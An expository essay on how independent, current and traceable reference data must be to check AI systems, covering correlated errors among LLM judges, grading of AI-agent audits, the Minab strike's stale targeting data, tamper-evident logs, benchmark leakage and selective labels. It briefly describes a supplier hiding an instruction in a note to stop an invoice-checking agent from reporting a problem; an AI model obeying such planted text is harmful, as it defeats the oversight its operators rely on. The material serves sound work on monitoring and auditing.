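The main problem in Gujarat was dishonesty. The colleges used the same equipment and methods as the auditors, which was enough to expose figures that nobody had properly measured. Their checks would not have exposed a flaw in the method itself, such as an instrument that always reads too low, because the colleges would have got the same low reading.

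### Programs that fail together

Engineers sometimes guard against software errors by having separate teams write the same program. They run all the versions at once and accept the majority answer. This works best when the programs fail independently, so that two of them rarely go wrong on the same input.

Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986) tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Students at two American universities wrote 27 programs from one specification, without discussing the work with each other. Each program had to decide from radar readings whether to launch a missile interceptor. After each program had passed 200 test cases, the researchers ran it on a million more and compared its answers with those of a heavily tested reference program.

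Individually, the programs were very reliable, and 23 of them were right in more than 99.9% of cases. But two or more failed together in 1,255 cases, compared with about 126 expected if the programs had failed independently at their individual rates. In two cases, eight programs failed at once.

About half of the faults involved more than one program. For example, three points lie on a straight line if the angle between them is 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one programmer forgot the same case. Programs from both universities shared faults, so a common teacher can't explain them. One possible explanation is that some parts of a problem are hard for everyone. Knight and Leveson concluded only that voting may be less reliable than the theory of independent failures predicts, not that it is useless.

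Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with AI coding agents. They used 23 models and three programming languages, and 48 of the 69 resulting programs passed the initial tests. Two or more of these programs failed together in 429 of a million cases, compared with about 115 expected if they had failed independently. The most common mistake was again in geometry. To check whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, many agents calculated the circle that passes through all three, which can be bigger than the smallest circle that contains them.

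Voting still helped. Single programs failed in 387 cases on average, while groups of three that voted failed in 131. About two thirds of the groups never failed, but the worst failed in 419 cases. Voting corrects one program's mistake only when the other two programs get the case right.

### Language models that make the same mistakes

Companies increasingly use one language model to check another's work, often assuming that a model from a different developer will make different mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined how 71 models answered about 14,000 multiple-choice questions, each with three wrong options. When two models both got a question wrong, they picked the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong options at random.

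Models from the same company agreed slightly more often on wrong answers, but accuracy had a larger effect. The more accurate two models were, the more their mistakes coincided. A checker from a different vendor may therefore be less independent than a buyer hopes, especially if both vendors' models are accurate.

Shared mistakes also distort test scores. When Kim and colleagues used one model's answers to mark the other models' answers, less accurate models scored too high, because the marking model accepted wrong answers that it had also given. The shared database in the earlier example creates the same problem.

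Models' errors are also correlated when they make forecasts. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini answered 568 yes-or-no questions about future events. The correlation between two models' errors ranged from 0.74 to 0.82, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means a perfect match. Some of this correlation is unavoidable, because an event that nobody expected makes every forecaster wrong in the same direction.

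One possible remedy is to use a panel of models. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested a panel of nine models from seven developers. In one test, the models were asked to choose the better of two answers in 1,000 cases where the right choice was known. The majority was right 92.7% of the time, while the best single model was right 95.5% of the time. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.44. If their errors had been independent, the majority would have been right about 99.5% of the time.

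In another test the judges decided whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. All nine agreed on 319 of the 1,000 pairs, and they were wrong on 9.1% of those. An answer counted as wrong if it differed from the majority answer of 100 people. Some of those people disagreed with each other, so a few of the judges' wrong answers may be defensible. Asking the judges to reason step by step made their errors more similar. Some of the nine models are now old, but Kim and colleagues' finding about accuracy gives little reason to expect newer ones to be more independent.

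The choice of judges also affects the result. Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*, studied judges from four model families, each a set of models that one developer builds in a similar way. The judges favoured answers from their own family by 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points. Replacing a panel balanced between the families with another panel changed the outcome of 18.5% of comparisons.

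### How much a second checker adds

Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026), in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, use a standard formula to show what these correlations mean for an audit. Suppose a system and its checker each miss a fault with probability p, and their misses have a correlation of r. The chance that both miss it follows in three steps:

1. Count a miss as 1 and a catch as 0. The average is then p, and the variance, which measures spread, is p(1 − p).
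2. The covariance is the chance that both miss minus p², which is what that chance would be if the misses were unrelated.
3. The correlation r is the covariance divided by the variance, so the covariance is r × p(1 − p). Adding p² gives the chance that both miss:

p² + r × p(1 − p)

With p = 0.10 and r = 0.44, this is 0.01 + 0.44 × 0.09, or about 5%. Independent checkers would both miss only 1%. The table shows the effect on 1,000 faults, of which the system misses 100:

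| Correlation | Faults that the checker also misses | Faults that the checker catches |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 90 |
| 0.2 | 28 | 72 |
| 0.44 | 50 | 50 |
| 0.9 | 91 | 9 |
| 1 | 100 | 0 |

At a correlation of 0.9, the checker still catches 90% of all faults when tested alone, so it looks accurate. But it catches very few of the faults that the system missed, which are the ones that matter.

Similar arithmetic shows what a panel is worth. If n judges' errors are independent and each has variance v, the variance of their average is v/n. If every pair of judges has correlation r, each judge's error also has a covariance of rv with the errors of the other n − 1, and the variance of the average becomes v/n × [1 + (n − 1)r]. The panel therefore reduces random error only as much as this number of independent judges would:

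n ÷ [1 + (n − 1)r]

Nine judges with a correlation of 0.44 are worth about two independent votes (9 ÷ 4.52). A hundred such judges would be worth 2.24, and no panel of them, however large, could be worth more than 2.27 (1 ÷ 0.44). Kohli estimates that a panel of people would be worth four to six independent votes on the sentence tests, so people also share mistakes, but fewer.

Ghanem and Al-Bander acknowledge that the 0.44 correlation comes from models that judged pieces of text, not from audits. The correlation between an AI system and its auditor could be higher or lower.

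### Grading an audit from 0 to 3

Professional rules usually treat an auditor as either independent or not. Ghanem and Al-Bander propose giving each audit of an AI agent, meaning software that plans and acts with little supervision, three grades from 0 to 3. The first is for who controls the auditor and the second for what the auditor's technology shares with the agent's:

| Grade | Who controls the auditor | What the two share |
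|---|---|---|
| 0 | The agent or its operators review their own work | The same model, tools and hosting |
| 1 | A second team with the same bosses | Tools, safeguards or hosting, but with a different version of the model |
| 2 | An outside firm that the company hires and pays | At most a cloud provider |
| 3 | A third party, such as a regulator or insurer, appoints and pays the auditor | No AI model and no route to the data |

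If a vendor won't disclose which model it uses, the second grade can't be higher than 1. The third grade depends on whether anyone could have altered the evidence without detection. It is lowest for the agent's own account of its work and highest for records that resist tampering from the start.

The audit's overall grade is the lowest of the three, because a serious weakness in any one of them can ruin the audit. If a regulator appoints an auditor who uses the agent's model and relies on the agent's reports, the grades are 3, 0 and 0. An overall grade of 0 is fairer than the average of 1, because the auditor is likely to repeat the agent's mistakes.

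The rule about separate data also applies to simple software. A program that compares invoices with purchase orders by fixed rules shares no AI model with the agent, but if it gets its records through the same faulty connection, it will work from the same incomplete records.

### The 5.9% figure

Ghanem and Al-Bander apply the grades to an agent that matches a company's invoices with its orders and deliveries. An internal audit team uses a second agent from the same model family to check the first one's work. In one example, a supplier stops the first agent from reporting a problem by hiding an instruction in a note.

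They assume that each agent misses 10% of faults, that 90% of those misses come from causes the two agents share, and that the team reports 60% of what its agent catches. Under these assumptions, of the faults the first agent missed, the second catches 9.9% and the audit reports 5.9% (0.6 × 9.9%).

Nobody has measured these inputs in a real audit. If the shared portion varies from 80% to 95% and the reporting rate from 40% to 80%, the result ranges from 2.0% to 15.7%. The calculation also omits any faults that the human auditors find themselves. So 5.9% illustrates the effect of a high correlation and should not be quoted as the detection rate of internal audits.

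The same model gives results for other arrangements:

| Who audits | Technology | Missed faults that the audit reports |
|---|---|---|
| Internal team | Same model family | 5.9% |
| Outside firm that the company pays | Same model family | 8.9% |
| Internal team | No shared AI model, separate data | 51.6% |

In this model, changing the technology helps far more than hiring an outside firm. That result depends on its assumptions, including that an outside firm reports 90% of what it catches. Evidence from Gujarat suggests that 90% is too high when the client chooses and pays the firm. Under the old system there, surprise checks found about 44% of readings over the limit, while the auditors reported only about 16%. The 51.6% figure is also uncertain because it assumes that a mix of models from different vendors shares very few mistakes. With the correlation that Kohli measured, it falls to about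 31%.

The lowest-grade rule has a weakness too. The internal team with separate technology gets an overall grade of 1, while an audit with three grades of 2 gets a 2, even though the second audit reports only 45.8% of the same faults in the model. Ghanem and Al-Bander therefore want auditors to publish all three grades. This seems right, since a buyer who knows which grade is low can decide what to fix.

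### What each view can concede

Supporters of separate instruments can accept that the second instrument doesn't always need to work differently from the first. In Gujarat, the auditors were dishonest but their equipment was fine, so it was enough to have other people use ordinary equipment. A better instrument also helps little if the person reading it has a reason to keep quiet. The 737 MAX lacked both an independent instrument and an independent checker.

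A checker can be outside the company and still not be independent enough. A laboratory that uses a language model to label its test cases may repeat the vendor's mistakes in its answer key. If vendors can choose between laboratories, the laboratories will also have a reason to be lenient.

A hospital has less reason than a vendor to overstate a tool's accuracy, but the managers who bought it may not want to learn that it doesn't work. Supporters of local testing could have someone from another hospital recheck a random sample of patient records, which would cost much less than repeating the whole test.

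Banks can make a similar concession and keep their internal teams. An outsider could recheck some of a team's findings and publish the results, as the Upstart monitor did. The team could also use ordinary software for questions with a definite answer, such as whether two invoices have the same number, and use language models only for questions that need judgement.

Under Gujarat's original system of compulsory checks, plants paid for reports that the regulator considered useless. Better rules made the reports much more honest, but the new fee was nearly twice what plants had been paying, and the rechecks cost extra. A law requiring checks may achieve little if it lets companies choose and pay their own auditors.

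### An experiment that could settle more

Several disagreements remain because nobody knows how often auditors and AI systems miss the same faults in practice. Ghanem and Al-Bander propose measuring this by planting known faults in test agents and having other agents look for them. Some auditors would share the test agent's model and tools, and others would share little or nothing. The experiment would also need agents without planted faults to count false alarms, because an auditor that flagged everything would catch every fault.

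*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) sets out a way to test whether programs written by AI fail independently, and applies it to twelve models, 224 problems and five programming languages. An audit experiment could use the same method to compare groups that use one model with groups that use several.

The experiment would need groups of at least three auditors, because results from pairs can't show whether adding more would help. Taiko Toeda, who replicated Ghanem and Al-Bander's calculations, pointed out that pairs produce the same results whether some faults are impossible for any auditor of a given kind to catch, or all faults can be caught but some are harder to catch than others.

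| Number of auditors | All miss the fault, if some faults defeat everyone | All miss the fault, if faults only vary in difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 4.9% |
| 3 | 4.7% | 3.2% |
| 9 | 4.6% | 0.9% |

In the first situation, a company gains almost nothing from a third auditor of the same kind and should look for a different kind. In the second, it could add cheap auditors and investigate whenever any of them raised an alarm, although this would produce more false alarms. The earlier calculation that nine judges are worth about two applies to averaging their votes, so it doesn't rule out adding auditors in this way.

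Researchers could test organisational independence at the same time by borrowing Gujarat's design. Companies would choose and pay half of the auditors, while a central pool paid the rest and assigned them at random. Within each half, some auditors would use the same model family as the system and others would not. If each of the four groups were tested on 100 faults that the system had missed, researchers could measure a catch rate of 50% to within about ten percentage points, which is precise enough to distinguish it from the 9.9% that Ghanem and Al-Bander calculate for a shared model family.

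Measuring honesty would take a larger trial, because honesty varies between auditors and not between faults. The auditors would also have to believe the job was real. In the blood lead study, laboratories did much better on samples they knew were tests, and an auditor who recognises a planted fault has a strong incentive to report it.

The case for internal teams would be much stronger if auditors chosen by the companies they audit reported nearly everything they caught. If they hid a large share of it, as auditors in Gujarat did, companies should not choose their own auditors. If models from different families still missed most of the same faults, changing vendor would not be enough, and auditors would need more checks by people or rule-based software.

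## How recent and how traceable the reference data must be

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war on Iran, a US missile strike hit a primary school in the southern town of Minab. A UN mission reported 157 deaths, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026), and Iranian officials say at least 175 people died. Most of the dead were children. The building had once belonged to the naval base next door, and US planners' data still labelled it a military target.

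In March, The New York Times (2026) reported a military inquiry's preliminary finding that officers at Central Command, the headquarters running the war, had set the coordinates using outdated data from the Defense Intelligence Agency. The newspaper's own comparison of satellite images showed that a fence had separated the building from the base between 2013 and 2016. The images also showed three new public entrances, a sports field painted on the asphalt, and pink and blue walls.

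An intelligence analyst noticed the changes in 2019 but recorded them in a tool with no link to the official target database, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which summarises a Los Angeles Times report. Staff reviewed the building several times, but nobody corrected its entry. The database, called MIDB, dates from the 1980s and relies heavily on manual input. Its automated replacement, MARS, is years behind schedule.

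The Decoder adds that the imagery used for the strike was seven years old. If so, it dated from about 2019 and should already have shown the fence. Newer imagery would have helped only if somebody had compared it with the label.

### The disputed role of AI

US planners used the Maven Smart System, made by the American company Palantir. Maven combines radar, satellite images and intercepted communications in one display, ranks targets and proposes how to strike them (Klare 2026, *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*). It helped the attackers hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, according to *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor 2026).

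Accounts differ on AI's part in the Minab strike. Officials told The New York Times in March that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error. A week later, Albergotti's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (2026), an article for Semafor, cited former military officials and other sources who blamed the people who compile target lists over many years. Albergotti writes that the military chooses fixed sites such as the Minab base long in advance and mostly uses AI to find unknown or moving targets.

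Later reports described a larger role for AI. According to EconoTimes, Bloomberg reported that Maven had recommended the school site. According to Erfan (2026), in *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*, a newsletter hostile to the Trump administration, officials involved in the inquiry also told Bloomberg that overreliance on AI had contributed to the strike, along with old imagery and staff cuts. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (Outlook India, September 2026). David Petraeus, a retired US general, believes a person made the final decision.

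These accounts may not contradict each other. Maven could have recommended the building because the database listed it as a military site. In that case, the software would have worked as designed and still recommended a school. An officer who checked the recommendation against the same database would have found nothing wrong, like the tester in the earlier invented example.

The Pentagon could settle some of this by publishing the findings of its probe into the Iran school strike. The Associated Press (2026) reported in July that the military had evidence almost immediately that a missile had hit the site of a school. Members of Congress demanded the findings that month (Stewart and Ali, 2026), but the Pentagon had still not released them by late November. Most of what the public knows therefore comes from anonymous officials, some of whom may want to protect their own agency.

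### A comparison that somebody acts on

The strike suggests that a correct outside source helps only if someone compares it with the record in use. The analyst's note was one such source, and there were public ones too. Albergotti writes that even a scan of Iranian business listings turned up the school. The military also has an optional procedure for checking the intelligence behind a target, called target vetting, but The Decoder reports that it is unclear whether anyone started that process.

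Comparing the records would have been feasible. If an analyst needed an hour to compare one entry with a recent image and a public map, 125 people could have checked 1,000 sites in one eight-hour day. Because buildings stay in one place, a much smaller team could have done most of this work in the months before the war.

CNN's reporting, however, suggests that the military had a warning and ignored it. According to a summary by the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, *知情人士：美袭击伊朗女校因指挥官忽视情报过时警告* (袁, 2026), both MIDB and MARS indicated that staff had to update the Iranian entries before using them, but senior commanders overrode the warnings to save time. Analysts, who were under pressure to supply targets quickly, updated the entries for mobile threats such as missile launchers first and never got to many of the fixed sites. One of CNN's sources said officials knew within days how the mistake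 had happened and that "it was obviously old info", according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals*.

If CNN's sources are right, linking the analyst's tool to the database might not have been enough, because commanders could have overridden that warning too. A stale entry needs to trigger a consequence, as too many exceptions do in the Basel back-test. For example, the software could keep an overdue site off the strike list until a named officer had looked at a current image. Commanders could exempt missile launchers that were about to fire, but they could have waited an hour before striking a building that had stood in the same place for more than ten years.

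*Three questions regarding the US' strike on the Minab school in Iran* (Bo, 2026) makes a legal argument for such a rule. Targeting platforms of this kind can already flag old data and prompt users to verify it. Bo argues that planners violated their duty to take feasible precautions if they fed the system outdated data and failed to set up these functions properly.

The problem is older than AI. In 1999 the CIA, using outdated maps, mistook the Chinese embassy in Belgrade for the headquarters of a Yugoslav arms agency, and an American air strike on the embassy killed three people. Military planners had assumed that the CIA had verified the site.

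### How fast records go wrong

No single age limit suits every database, because some facts change faster than others. Suppose that correct records go wrong at a steady rate k per year. In a short period Δt, a share k × Δt of the records that are still correct becomes wrong. Repeating this step over t years leaves a correct share of

e^(−kt)

where e is about 2.718. If 2% of records change each year, the share still correct after seven years is e^(−0.14), or 87%, so 13% are wrong. To keep errors under 1%, the share still correct must stay above 0.99. Solving e^(−0.02t) = 0.99 gives t = 0.01005 ÷ 0.02, which is about half a year.

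| Records that change each year | Wrong after one year | Wrong after seven years | Recheck interval to keep errors under 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 0.5% | 3% | 2 years |
| 2% | 2% | 13% | 6 months |
| 10% | 10% | 50% | 5 weeks |
| 50% | 39% | 97% | 1 week |

The 50% in the last row is a continuous rate. It applies only to the records that are still correct, which become fewer over the year, so only 39% of all records are wrong after a year.

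These rates are illustrative, but an organisation can measure its own. It could take a random sample of 300 records that staff last confirmed five years ago and check whether they still match reality. If 27 are now wrong, 91% are still correct, and k is −ln(0.91) ÷ 5, or about 1.9% a year. With a sample of that size, the true rate could plausibly be from 1.2% to 2.6% a year.

"Under 1% wrong" can also mean two things. If an organisation rechecks every record every six months, the error rate stays under 1% even just before a recheck, when it is highest. If it instead rechecks a few records each day and covers the whole database once a year, the error rate is about 1% all year. The first approach costs twice as much, so a contract or regulation should specify which meaning applies.

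The formula assumes that all records are equally likely to change and all errors are equally serious, but a military planner should recheck buildings near homes more often than an isolated radar station. Aviation authorities similarly require more measurements of unusual aircraft designs. Regulation B requires only that data come from a "reasonable" period, which lenders must work out for themselves.

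If there is time between choosing a record and acting on it, checking the record then is better than relying on scheduled checks. An army that keeps 50,000 sites on file and plans to strike 1,000 of them needs to recheck only those 1,000, and the information will be hours old instead of months old. The warnings in MIDB and MARS apparently called for this kind of check.

### Three dates for one fact

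To know how old a record is, a checker needs to separate three dates. For the Minab building they were:

| Date | Minab |
|---|---|
| When the fact became true | Between 2013 and 2016, when the fence went up |
| When someone recorded it | 2019, in the unlinked tool |
| When someone fetched the data | Shortly before the strike, from a database without the 2019 note |

Database designers distinguish "valid time", when a fact was true in the world, from "transaction time", when the database recorded it. Confusing the two can make old information look new. If engineers copy a database to a new system in 2025, the software may stamp every entry with that year even though nobody has looked at the buildings it lists since 2013. Fetching an entry a minute before using it shows only that the connection works. A review date can also mislead, since staff reportedly reviewed the Minab building several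 times without correcting its label. A useful record states when and how someone last observed the fact.

The three dates also affect how a checker should judge a tool afterwards. Suppose a patient stops taking a blood thinner on 3 March, but the clinic doesn't record this until 20 March. On 10 March a tool warns the surgeon that the patient is taking the drug. The warning was wrong, so a checker measuring how often the whole pipeline misleads surgeons should count it as an error. A checker testing whether the model itself is faulty should rerun it on the record as it stood on 10 March, and will find that it responded correctly to the data it had.

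A careless checker might rerun the tool on today's record, which includes the correction. The tool would give the right answer, and the checker would overestimate how well it works in practice. To prevent this, hospitals and banks need to keep old versions of their records instead of overwriting them.

### Outcomes that arrive late

Rechecking a building can bring its description up to date, but an outcome can't be recorded until it happens. A lender that counts defaults in the first year has to wait a year to learn how this month's borrowers turned out. If it updates its scoring model every six months, its newest complete results are for borrowers scored by a model it has since replaced twice.

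A fast-growing lender will also underestimate its risk if it includes loans that are too new to have defaulted. Suppose 10% of borrowers default within a year, and a lender made 1,000 loans a year ago and 9,000 last month. It defines default as 90 days without a payment, so none of the new borrowers can have defaulted yet. The lender sees 100 defaults among 10,000 loans and reports a rate of 1%. Counting only loans at least a year old gives the correct rate of 10%.

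A lender can get an earlier answer by comparing new loans with older ones at the same age. Suppose a model predicts 400 defaults in the first year among 10,000 new loans, and in past years 30% of first-year defaults had appeared by the sixth month. The lender should see about 120 defaults by that point. If it sees 180, it learns six months early that the year's total will probably be about 600. The method fails if the timing of defaults changes, for instance because the government lets borrowers postpone payments.

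Early signs are therefore best used as a warning, with the full outcome as the final test. Sweden's breast-imaging platform has a similar trade-off, because longer follow-up reveals more missed cancers but limits the test to older images.

### Who could have altered the record

Dates help only if nobody has changed them. To establish where a record came from, a checker also has to ask who could have altered it without being noticed. Ghanem and Al-Bander, whose third grade for an audit depends on this question, describe four kinds of evidence about what an AI agent did:

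| Kind of record | Tampering it exposes | Tampering it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's own account | None | Any |
| Logs kept by the provider | The agent changes its own record | The operator or provider rewrites the log |
| Signed logs with an outside witness | Someone rewrites the log later | The provider invents an entry before signing it |
| Records made in attested hardware | The provider invents an entry | Someone compromises the hardware's own security |

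Each kind also exposes everything that the kinds above it do. The third works as follows:

1. Software calculates a hash of each record, which is a short code that changes if anyone alters even one character.
2. It combines the hashes in pairs, then combines the results in pairs, until a single hash, called the root, represents the whole log.
3. An outside party, the witness, keeps a dated copy of the root.
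4. An auditor later recalculates the root from the log. If someone has changed an old record, the result won't match the witness's copy.

A provider could still write a false entry and sign it. Attested hardware prevents this by running the program in a protected part of the processor, which also signs a statement of which code ran. An auditor can then confirm that the approved program produced the record.

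In Ghanem and Al-Bander's example, an agent checks invoices, and an employee with access to the company's computers deletes a suspicious payment from the agent's list of exceptions. An internal audit team can't detect the deletion from ordinary provider logs. With a witnessed log, the deletion is certain to show up when the auditor recalculates the root.

Ghanem and Al-Bander acknowledge that none of the faults in their model needs the fourth kind of evidence. Witnessed logs are therefore probably enough for most companies, unless the provider has a reason to invent records. Stronger evidence also reduces privacy, because it means keeping more data about people for longer. Ghanem and Al-Bander suggest protecting only the records that an audit's conclusions depend on.

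None of this would have saved the school in Minab, where the reported failures were neglect and haste, not tampering. If an entry listing the building as a naval facility had been signed and witnessed, it would have been authentic but still ten years out of date.

### Intact but incomplete

A record can also be genuine and up to date but incomplete. Ghanem and Al-Bander report an example from Certisyn, a company that sells verification services and measured its own system. Certisyn's software read 3,413 public web addresses a total of 4,734 times and stored a hash of each reading, so anyone could later tell whether a page had changed.

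For 74 of the addresses, the software read exactly 8,388,608 bytes (2 to the power of 23), the most it would read from one address. It is very unlikely that 74 unrelated files were all that size, so the software had almost certainly cut them off. Each hash was correct for the part that the software had read. Even if Certisyn had witnessed the hash, produced it in attested hardware and signed it, the hash would not have covered the rest of the file. The company excluded these addresses and eight others whose compressed files the software may have cut off in the same way.

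Comparing file lengths is also a poor way to detect changes. Certisyn found 298 pages whose hash had changed between readings, and a check of length alone would have missed 294 of them (99%) because their byte counts were the same as before.

Truncated data can cause harm. In autumn 2020 Public Health England left almost 16,000 positive COVID-19 tests out of its daily figures because its old spreadsheet format couldn't hold enough rows. The rows that fit were accurate, but contact tracers started late on the missing cases.

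Ghanem and Al-Bander want every important record to have a declared scope, an idea they take from Certisyn. It has three parts: whether the reading finished, what population the data came from, and what was left out and why. A hospital testing a sepsis model might declare that its export finished, that it covers all adult stays from March to August, and that it omits patients transferred within an hour because their records were incomplete. If a record has no declared scope, an auditor may draw conclusions only about the part that someone observed.

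A declaration can be wrong, so someone should check it against a separate count. If the hospital's export contains 65,536 stays and the admissions office counted 71,000, about 5,500 are missing. A total of exactly 65,536 is also suspicious by itself, because it is the most rows the old spreadsheet format can hold.

### Test questions that leak

Provenance also matters because a developer may have trained a model on the data that a tester later uses to check it. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming problems that OpenAI released in August 2024 with the researchers behind the original SWE-bench. Each problem comes from a real fault in public software. The model receives the code and a description of the fault, and its solution passes if it satisfies automated tests.

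The problems in SWE-bench Verified had a clear origin and people had reviewed them, but the original fixes were on the public internet, where AI companies collect training data. In February 2026, OpenAI said the benchmark had lost its value, according to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (September 2026). Models had seen some of the problems in training, and many of the tests OpenAI audited rejected correct solutions.

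Leaked answers raise a model's score. Suppose a model has memorised the answers to 100 problems in a 500-problem test and can solve 60% of the other 400. It gets 340 right and scores 68%. A weaker model that has memorised 200 answers and can solve only 50% of the other 300 scores 70%, so a buyer comparing the scores would choose the weaker model.

The two faults that OpenAI found can also reinforce each other. For example, a test might require a function name that the description never mentions. A model that solves the problem but uses a different name would fail, while one that has memorised the original fix would pass.

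To help detect a leak, a tester can compare a model's scores on two sets of problems: those whose fixes became public before its developer finished collecting training data, and those whose fixes came out later. Suppose the model solves 70% of the older problems and 55% of the newer ones. The newer problems might be harder, so the tester should repeat the comparison with a model whose training data ended a year later. If the second model's score drops at a later date than the first's, memorisation is a better explanation than difficulty.

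Keeping the problems secret prevents this kind of leak, but outsiders then can't find the faulty tests. A tester could publish each set of problems after using it and write new ones for the next round.

### Provenance standards

Organisations can use several standards to describe where their data came from. PROV, which the World Wide Web Consortium published in 2013, links each item of data to the process that produced it and the person or organisation responsible. CycloneDX, a format for listing software components, has a machine-learning version that can also list models and data sets. RAND's *Data Provenance*, an entry in a security guide, recommends CycloneDX along with hashes and digital signatures.

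In *Blueprints of Trust*, Sidhpurwala, Fox and colleagues (2025) at the software company Red Hat wrote that a good provenance record should give the time, people, processes and systems involved at each stage. It should also include details such as how a sensor was calibrated or which program cleaned the data. Hashes or signatures taken along the way would reveal tampering. They wrote that the technical standards for such records were not yet finished, and that more than half the repositories on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing AI models, had incomplete documentation.

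There is little evidence that these standards make decisions more accurate. RAND's entry relies largely on advice from companies that sell related products and cites no measured benefit. A provenance record for the Minab entry might have shown that its information predated the fence, but the databases reportedly gave a similar warning and commanders ignored it.

The best evidence for traceable records comes from web security. Browsers use certificates to confirm that a website is genuine, and a false certificate can let an attacker impersonate a bank. Under a system called certificate transparency, companies that issue certificates add them to public logs that use the root method described above. In September 2015 Google found from these logs that Symantec, a major issuer, had created certificates for google.com without permission. After further problems, Google's Chrome browser stopped trusting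 Symantec's certificates.

The logs worked because Google was watching them for its own name and could punish the issuer. Researchers could test whether provenance records help in other fields by planting outdated entries in a practice database. Only half the analysts would see when someone had last observed each fact. Some in each group would also work under a tight deadline, because time pressure reportedly led commanders to override the warnings before Minab.

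## What to check against when the truth is hidden or disputed

A reference source can be independent, fresh and traceable and still not contain the right answer. No record shows whether a rejected loan applicant would have repaid, or whether a patient who stayed well after a warning would have fallen ill without it. Better record-keeping can't fill these gaps, so checkers need other methods.

### Applicants the lender turned away

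A lender learns whether someone repays only if it grants the loan. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem, because earlier decisions determine which cases get an outcome, or label. If a lender tests a new scoring model on its past borrowers, it tests the model only on people an older model rated safe.

Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues (2024), in *Fighting Sampling Bias*, had unusually good data for measuring the effect of sampling bias. Monedo, an online lender, had approved 1,967 applicants in Spain at random, including people it would normally have rejected. Of these, 66% fell at least three months behind on their payments, compared with 39% of the borrowers it had accepted in the usual way. Monedo historically accepted 20% to 40% of applicants. If that range applies here, between 73% and 84% of the people it rejected would have defaulted and between 16% and 27% would have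 repaid, which ordinary lending records would not have shown.

Lenders often try to fill the gap with reject inference, which means guessing how rejected applicants would have behaved and adding the guesses to the data. The crudest version assumes they would all have defaulted. Another uses a model built on accepted borrowers to predict each rejected applicant's outcome. A third, called parceling, assumes rejected applicants are somewhat riskier than accepted ones with the same score, but the lender has to decide how much riskier.

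The weakness of all these methods is that the guesses contain no new evidence about the people who were rejected. If a loan officer turned someone down because of a court judgment that isn't in the data, a model can't learn how much that judgment mattered. Kozodoi and colleagues trained models on Monedo's data using several methods and tested them on the random sample:

| How the lender treats rejected applicants | AUC | Defaults if it accepts the safest 20% to 40% |
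|---|---|---|
| Ignores them | 0.798 | 23.9% |
| Assumes they would all default | 0.668 | 31.4% |
| Predicts each outcome with the existing model | 0.803 | 24.6% |
| Uses parceling | 0.804 | 24.0% |
| Predicts outcomes only for selected applicants (the researchers' own method) | 0.817 | 22.1% |

Most of the gains were tiny, and the crudest guess made results noticeably worse. Guessing helped much more with testing a model than with training one. When the researchers tested a model only on accepted borrowers, their estimate of its AUC was typically wrong by about 0.12. They then gave each rejected applicant a random outcome based on their predicted risk, recalculated the AUC, repeated this many times, and averaged the results. This reduced the typical error to about 0.01. But the result comes from one lender, Monedo, and the researchers could confirm it only because Monedo had approved some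 applicants at random.

### The price of a random sample

Approving a small random sample of loan applicants gives the cleanest answer, but it costs money. About 1,300 people in Monedo's random sample defaulted, whereas about 770 of 1,967 ordinary customers would have. To estimate profits, Kozodoi and colleagues assume an average loan of $375 at 17.33% interest, and in one scenario the lender loses half of what each defaulter owes. Under those assumptions, each extra default costs about $220, so the 530 extra defaults would cost about $117,000.

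They also estimate that more accurate testing would add about $29 of profit per loan by helping the lender decide how many applicants to accept. If a random sample added as much profit, it would pay for itself after about 4,000 loans. That calculation leaves out the harm to borrowers who would end up with debts they can't pay and damaged credit records.

A lender can reduce the harm by approving fewer of the riskiest applicants and giving each one more weight. For example, it could approve one in ten of those who narrowly failed and count each as ten people, then approve one in 50 of the others who failed and count each as 50. The results would be less precise, because a single default in the second group would count 50 times.

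### Lenient and strict judges

In bail decisions, a court learns whether a defendant will return for trial only if a judge releases that person. Few people would accept a court releasing defendants at random to test a computer model. *The Selective Labels Problem*, a 2017 paper by Lakkaraju and colleagues, instead uses a method called contraction, which relies on some judges releasing more people than others.

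Suppose a court randomly assigns 1,000 defendants to each of two judges. The lenient judge releases 900, of whom 180 fail to return. The strict judge releases 800, of whom 150 fail to return. A tester can then compare a model with the strict judge:

1. The model ranks the lenient judge's 900 released defendants by risk.
2. The tester removes the 100 riskiest, as if the model had jailed them. Suppose 60 of these had failed to return.
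3. That leaves 800 released defendants, of whom 120 failed to return.

The model would have jailed as many people as the strict judge, with 30 fewer failures to return. The tester doesn't have to guess any outcomes, because the lenient judge released all 900 people.

This works only if the court assigns cases at random, since otherwise the lenient judge may get safer defendants. It also can't show what would happen if the court released more than 90% of defendants, or whether the model would have been right about the 100 whom even the lenient judge jailed.

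Sometimes every expert makes the same decision about a certain kind of case, so there are no differences between experts to exploit. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) suggests treating the shared decision as the right answer if there is reason to think that the experts agree because of their expertise. This condition matters because judges who share a prejudice would also agree.

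### Warnings that change what happens

A tool's advice can also change the outcome that a checker later compares it with. Suppose a tool warns about 100 patients, 60 of whom would develop sepsis without treatment. Doctors treat all 100 and prevent 40 of the cases. The records then show 20 cases of sepsis and 80 apparent false alarms, although only 40 of the warnings were false. More effective treatment would make the tool look even less accurate.

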